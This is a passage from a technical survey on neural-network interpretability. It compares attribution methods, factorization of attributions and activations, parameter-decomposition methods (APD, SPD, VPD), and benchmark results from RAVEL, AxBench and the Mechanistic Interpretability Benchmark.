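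The graphs also varied between training runs. Li rewrote each latent from one run as a sparse combination of latents from another, which reproduced 85 percent of the first run's graph, measured by squared size. When Li used only the latents that were active in the second run, this fell to 47 percent. Most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff, since restoring the tenth of the inactive latents closest to it recovered 73 percent of the loss. Attribution tables built from two sets of TopK latents could therefore look very different even if the two dictionaries contain similar directions.

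### Features that a correct attribution leaves out

Sometimes a zero attribution correctly measures a unit's contribution to the present output, but the researcher wants to know whether the unit could affect the output at other activations. Suppose the output is max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2) and both activations are 0.5. The output is 0 here and everywhere on the path from zero, so integrated gradients give both units 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) treats a similar case as a failure because the units would affect the output in a nearby region. In this example, raising both activations to 1.5 would give an output of 1. But integrated gradients measure contributions to the present output, and neither unit contributed to it, so zero is correct.

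The choice of target excludes features in the same way. Suppose three independent units respond to legs, collars and grass, and each has a variance of 1. The dog score is 2 × legs + 3 × collar + 1 × grass, and the cow score is 2 × legs + 1 × collar + 4 × grass. PCA on the attributions returns the three units as its components, but their shares of the variance (in percent) depend on the target:

| Target | Legs | Collar | Grass |
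|---|---|---|---|
| Dog score | 29 | 64 | 7 |
| Cow score | 19 | 5 | 76 |
| Dog score minus cow score | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Both scores, in separate columns | 23 | 29 | 49 |

The collar is the top component for the dog score, and grass is the top component for the cow score. Legs contribute nothing to the difference between the two scores because they raise both equally. They help the network distinguish animals from cars, but not dogs from cows. Every attribution in the table is exact, so a better attribution method would not change these rankings.

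Features can also disappear because their effects cancel. In Liu and colleagues' digit network, one unit's positive and negative paths nearly cancelled. Such a unit would become important if someone edited only some of those paths. Taking absolute values or squares over the dataset doesn't help, because the effects cancel within each input. Correlated features can also have opposite effects, as in the suggested explanation for CoinRun's unexpected signs. Each feature then has its own attribution, but a method that adds the attributions loses both.

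How often a feature occurs also affects its rank. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 10 on one input in 10,000 and zero otherwise, while another has an attribution of 1 on half of all inputs and zero otherwise. Their variances are about 0.01 and 0.25, so PCA ranks the common feature 25 times higher, even though the rare one has ten times the effect when it occurs. If the researcher collected enough examples for the rare feature to appear in 1 percent of the sample, its variance would rise to 0.99 and it would rank first, but the researcher would need to know which inputs to look for.

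If a feature never occurs in the sample, its activation is zero on every row, so its attribution from a baseline of zero is also zero, even if the gradient is large. This is a serious limitation when looking for behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase. Factorizing activations has the same limitation, but factorizing attributions also misses features that are active in the sample but affect the output only on inputs outside it.

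### The cost of better attributions

Path averaging multiplies the number of backward passes by the number of points on the path. It corrects saturation and reduces noise, but it does not distinguish redundant units from units that need each other, or remove the effects of the choice of target or data.

Using several targets keeps features that matter for different outputs. Each target normally needs its own backward pass and its own set of columns, so explaining 1,000 classes with 2,048 units takes about 2 million columns. The researcher must also decide how to weight each target. In the last row of the table above, grass has the largest share, but halving the cow score would put the collar first.

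Ablation avoids the errors of gradients, but detecting every kind of redundancy requires testing every combination of components. This takes 2ⁿ forward passes for n components, or about a trillion for 40.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a ranking of components instead. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards the values they have on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the output changes less. Because it changes many components at once, it can detect some forms of redundancy. It averaged 5.6 on the benchmark that Edin and colleagues used, though on the secret test set, where the runner-up had 1.95.

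The size of this lead is hard to interpret because, as Arora and colleagues point out, the benchmark's score has no upper limit and mostly reflects performance when the selection is large. They devised a second measure that rewards small selections, on which integrated gradients did slightly better than the main version of their method for some types of component. Their method also produces one score per component for a whole dataset, so it can rank the parts of an existing factorization but cannot fill a table with a separate row for each input.

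The rankings suggest that gradients are less reliable for MLP blocks than for attention heads. The weaker gradient methods agreed with the learned ranking about attention heads but disagreed about MLP blocks. Single ablations and the stronger gradient methods were closer to the learned ranking.

### From gradients to ablation in parameter decomposition

A line of work on network parameters has replaced gradient attributions with learned estimates of what can be ablated on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) began it with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and trains a set of components with three aims: they should add up to that vector, each input should need only a few of them, and each should be simple.

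On each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the largest attributions and trains them to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues chose gradients to avoid testing every combination of ablations. APD still needs a backward pass for every output dimension, which would mean tens of thousands of passes for a language model's vocabulary. A component whose gradient had saturated could also be left out of the top k on an input where the output depends on it.

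Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped gradient attributions, arguing that they often approximate causal importance poorly. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to another. A small learned function assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the network still gives the same output. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. A penalty on the sum of gᵖ, where p is a positive number the researcher chooses, pushes the importances down.

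In the redundant example, suppose two parts supply the activations in min(1, h₁ + h₂), each with a value of 1. If both had an importance of zero, the sum would fall below 1 in half of all random draws, lowering the output. To keep the output intact under every draw, the importances must add up to at least 1. SPD therefore can't overlook both parts, whereas gradients and single ablations do. But how it divides the importance between them depends on the penalty's exponent, p. If p is below 1, either (1, 0) or (0, 1) minimizes the penalty, so one part looks essential and the other irrelevant even though they are equivalent. If p is above 1, (0.5, 0.5) minimizes the penalty.

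SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some that APD had failed to decompose. In one network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units, APD had split the output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that work together as a single unit, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider the correct answer. But they attribute APD's mistake to a poor choice of k rather than to its use of gradients. SPD also changed the form of the components and removed the need to choose k, so these results don't isolate the benefit of replacing gradients with ablation.

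Random ablations can also miss errors in the importance values. Suppose ten parts could each produce the output alone, and all ten had an importance of zero. A random draw would leave the sum of the parts below 1 only about once in 3.6 million tries, so training would almost never encounter the failure. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore adds an adversary in a method called VPD. The adversary uses gradient ascent to look for the permitted ablations that change the output most. In this example, it could expose the failure by shrinking all ten parts together.

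VPD requires that no combination of ablations among the unimportant parts change the output. If two parts cancel by contributing 5 and −5, removing both changes nothing, but removing one changes the output by 5. VPD therefore has to treat both as important, even though their attributions sum to zero. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorizes the data by giving each training input its own component, which reproduces the right output only for that input. Such components would pass a test that removes all the others at once, but they would interfere with one another if some of the others stayed.

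Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 important at each token. Keeping only the important ones raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12 percent of its training. VPD compares the model's whole next-token distribution before and after ablation, so researchers don't have to choose a single output. The results still depend on the data, since a mechanism that the model never uses on the training text will have zero importance everywhere.

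The decomposition was robust only to a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore control the output almost completely. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they have no settled rule for how much to require. They don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many parts that the network hardly uses, and counting all of those parts as important would make the explanation much longer just to cover extremely rare cases.

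VPD still relies on gradients, both to train the importance function and to find harmful ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradient attributions to trace how subcomponents influence one another, and they warn that these attributions tend to underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

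## Testing whether attribution features matter more

To show that weighting by influence finds features that matter more, researchers have to change features inside a network and measure how its behaviour changes. The attribution-based features should have larger or more specific effects than the same number of activation-based ones, including on inputs and outputs that the method did not use to find them.

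### What each test can establish

Ablation shows whether the output depends on a component while the rest of the network stays intact. It doesn't show that the component is enough to produce the output, and it misses components that have a backup.

To test whether a set of parts is enough, researchers keep only those parts and ablate everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for language models, score the result as

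f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the preference for the correct answer over an alternative. N is the whole network, C is the network with only the selected parts, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If f is 1, the selected parts reproduce the preference exactly. But f can exceed 1 when a method keeps the parts that support the answer and drops those that oppose it. In one set of results from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the parts of Gemma 2 that integrated gradients selected had an average f of 3.20. Such parts strongly favour the right answer but do not describe how the whole network behaves, so the benchmark also reports the average distance of f from 1.

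It can be hard to find a good set of parts by ablating them one at a time. On a task where Qwen 2.5 completes a sentence with the right name, ranking connections by their measured individual effects gave an average distance of 0.49, compared with 0.01 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual effects may not predict the effect of changing many connections together. They also used fewer examples for the slower measurements, which could explain part of the gap.

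Steering tests whether adding a direction to a network's activations changes its behaviour as intended. Steering may work by producing activations that never occur naturally, so success does not show that the network normally uses the direction.

Swapping a value between inputs mostly avoids this problem. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *RAVEL*, a benchmark of facts about cities, people and other entities. For example, they replace part of the activations for "Paris" with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent and nothing else, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people in Paris speak French. This supports a more specific claim than ablation does, but researchers need to know in advance which variable they are looking for.

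Removing patches of an image, as Chormai and colleagues did, tests only a component's heatmap and leaves the component itself in place.

### Selecting and testing on the same effect

A method that selects components by their estimated effect on a target has an advantage in any test of their effect on that target. Suppose a researcher computes attributions to a dog score on indoor photographs. Components A to D each have a strength of 2 and a gradient of 1, so each has an attribution of 2. Component E, from a factorization of activations, has an attribution of 1. B works only indoors, C contributes only the amount by which its strength exceeds 1.5, and D affects the dog score but not the cat score. The table shows how far each score falls:

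| Component | Dog score, strength cut by 10% | Dog score, component removed | Dog score, removed outdoors | Cat score, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of A to D | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When each feature's strength is cut by 10 percent, A to D have twice the effect of E, but this test only repeats the estimate used for the selection. With full removal, the ratio falls to about 1.6 because the gradient overestimated C's contribution. On outdoor photographs, the difference almost disappears. On the cat score, which was not used in the selection, E has nearly three times the average effect of A to D. D is still a good choice for explaining the dog score, but its attribution is not evidence that it matters to the network more generally.

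The benchmark results include a real example of this advantage. One test on the name task in GPT-2 small swapped in values from a contrasting input. Gradient estimates based on the same kind of swap had an average distance of 0.03 in that test, while estimates based on replacing values with their averages had a distance of 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the first kind of estimate matches the test more closely.

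The CoinRun experiment comes closest to testing attribution features on a held-out target, because its components came from the value estimate but the test counted failed levels. Olmo and colleagues' steering test is less independent because it measured token probabilities, which also determine the loss they used to choose latents.

CODEC's ablations measure accuracy on the class whose score the attributions explain. Melander and colleagues also drew the test images from the 50,000 photographs they had used to train both the attribution and activation autoencoders. Reusing the photographs does not clearly favour either method, but testing on new ones would show whether CODEC's advantage generalizes.

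### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison keeps the number of components, their sparsity, the reconstruction error, the intervention size and the tuning effort as equal as possible.

The number of components matters because changing more of a layer usually has more effect. When Huang and colleagues let each method change between about 1 and 50 percent of its dimensions, larger shares generally changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed more of the others. Components are harder to count when a dictionary splits one concept across several latents. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe (a classifier trained to detect a behaviour) tend to steer about equally well, so testing only one of them could underestimate how well the dictionary works.

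Sparsity trades off against reconstruction error, so researchers can compare methods at equal sparsity, at equal error, or across the whole tradeoff curve. Reconstruction error can also distort the results of an intervention, because replacing activations with their reconstruction changes the network even before a latent is altered. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) avoids this by adding the reconstruction error back after changing a latent.

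Interventions of equal size are difficult to define. Melander and colleagues removed equal percentages of channels for attribution and activation latents and combined the results across many percentages. However, removing a highly active channel changes the activations more than removing a barely active one. Researchers could also compare the effects of interventions that move the activations equally far from their original values.

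Tuning can change the apparent ranking of methods. In the steering benchmark *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, choosing the best on five instructions and testing it on five others. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions with repeated cross-validation. They also used simpler concept labels, which improved results for both prompting and autoencoders. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even though both use AxBench's rating system.

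### Comparing with ranked activation components

The most important baseline is to factorize the activations, rank the components with the same attribution method, and test the same number of top-ranked components as the attribution factorization produces. Without this baseline, an experiment can't show whether influence on the output has to be considered before the factorization or could be considered just as well afterwards. The duck example showed that the order can matter, but not how often it does in real networks.

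Several of the main comparisons leave this baseline out:

| Comparison | How the researchers chose activation components | Same attribution ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | First four of sixteen | No |
| CODEC | Correlation with the class | No |
| PRCA and PCA | Variance | No |
| Gradient and TopK autoencoders | Average over latents | No |
| DRSA and DSA | All four subspaces, scored by relevance | Yes |
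| LIB and PCA | Connections ranked by integrated gradients | Yes |

In CoinRun, ranking the sixteen activation components by attribution might have moved the coin and buzzsaw components to the front. Ranking latents by attribution could also narrow the gap between gradient and TopK autoencoders, because their strongest latents were about equally powerful. Chormai and colleagues included the most relevant single channel, but not the most relevant PCA direction.

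The two comparisons that apply the same attribution to both sides showed gains on some networks but not others. This modestly supports using influence earlier, when finding the features. Neither comparison includes non-negative factorization or sparse dictionaries trained on attributions.

### RAVEL

RAVEL measures how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged, then averages the two percentages. An intervention that did nothing would score about 0 on the first measure and 100 on the second, averaging about 50, so a score near 50 is not evidence that a method has separated the attributes.

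Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on entities and on prompt templates that the methods had not seen in training. These are the scores at each method's best layer:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected single units | 52.2 | 49.8 |
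| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by making swaps during training and adjusting the subspace until the model gives the desired answers. The multi-task version also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged. Some pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and language, were still hard to separate, which may reflect how the model stores them.

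Besides lacking labels during factorization, PCA and the autoencoder were at a disadvantage because the researchers selected their components with a classifier that predicts the attribute, whereas they selected single units by training on swaps. This difference in selection could explain part of the gap between single units and components.

### AxBench

AxBench tests 500 concepts at each of four locations, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For steering, another language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. A separate test measures how well each method detects concepts in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

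| Method | Trained through the model's output? | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | No | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using labels | No | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | No | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | No | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Yes | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 for steering, better than every method in the table. Choosing latents by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering, so a detection test is a poor substitute for an intervention.

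ReFT-r1 learns a direction that detects a concept and makes example responses containing it more likely. It detects concepts about as well as the difference in means and the linear probe, which use the same labelled examples, but steers much better. This suggests that using the model's response helps find directions that control behaviour. The supervised steering vector is also trained through the model's output but steered worst of all, so how a method uses the response matters too.

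Later work narrowed the gap for autoencoders. With the output-score filter from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, latents beat ReFT-r1 in the later layer of Gemma 2 9B and scored 13 percent below it in the earlier one. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. Their latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, in several subject areas, and adding the output filter helped only modestly. Selecting latents by their effect on the output may therefore matter less when the labels already fit the latents well.

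### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

One part of this benchmark swaps values to find where a model represents a known variable. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask on swaps to select the relevant single units, PCA components or autoencoder latents. The PCA and autoencoder entries are close to the missing baseline because they factorize activations first and then select features by their effect.

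The table shows how often swaps in Llama 3.1 8B produced the predicted answer, in percent and averaged over layers. The variables are a city's continent and country, the position of the correct option in two multiple-choice tasks, and the digit carried in two-digit addition:

| Method | Continent | Country | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
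| DAS | 75 | 58 | 77 | 74 | 54 |
| Single units | 68 | 53 | 66 | 69 | 47 |
| PCA components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 72 | 37 |
| Autoencoder latents | 64 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 38 |
| Whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Latents did worse than single units on every variable here, even with the same selection procedure. PCA beat single units only on the science questions. It may have done poorly on the colour questions because there were only about 100 examples. The model might add numbers without representing a carried digit, so the low scores for addition don't necessarily mean that the methods failed.

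DAS scored highest throughout, but it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for testing. Held-out examples guard against memorizing particular inputs but don't remove this advantage. In the 2025 shared task, two extensions of DAS did better than DAS on city attributes. One raised the continent score from 75 to 84 and the country score from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

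### No direct test of attribution factorization

None of these published results involves factorizing attributions. Huang and colleagues cite the PRCA paper but test ordinary PCA. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses attributions to rank parts of a model, not to construct features. Both feature-finding entries in the shared task extended DAS.

AxBench tests integrated gradients and input times gradient only on detection. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and attributed its output to individual tokens, so the results provide little evidence about which features influence the language model's own output. Integrated gradients scored 0.426 and input times gradient scored 0.246. The second score is so far below chance that reversing the ranking would give 0.754, which suggests a problem with the sign rather than a lack of information.

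PRCA could be tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with little modification, because any activation vector can be expressed in its full set of perpendicular directions and converted back. CODEC would first need a way to turn its attribution patterns into changes in activations. Using the existing mask to select both PRCA directions and PCA components would show whether the gradient information improves the directions themselves.
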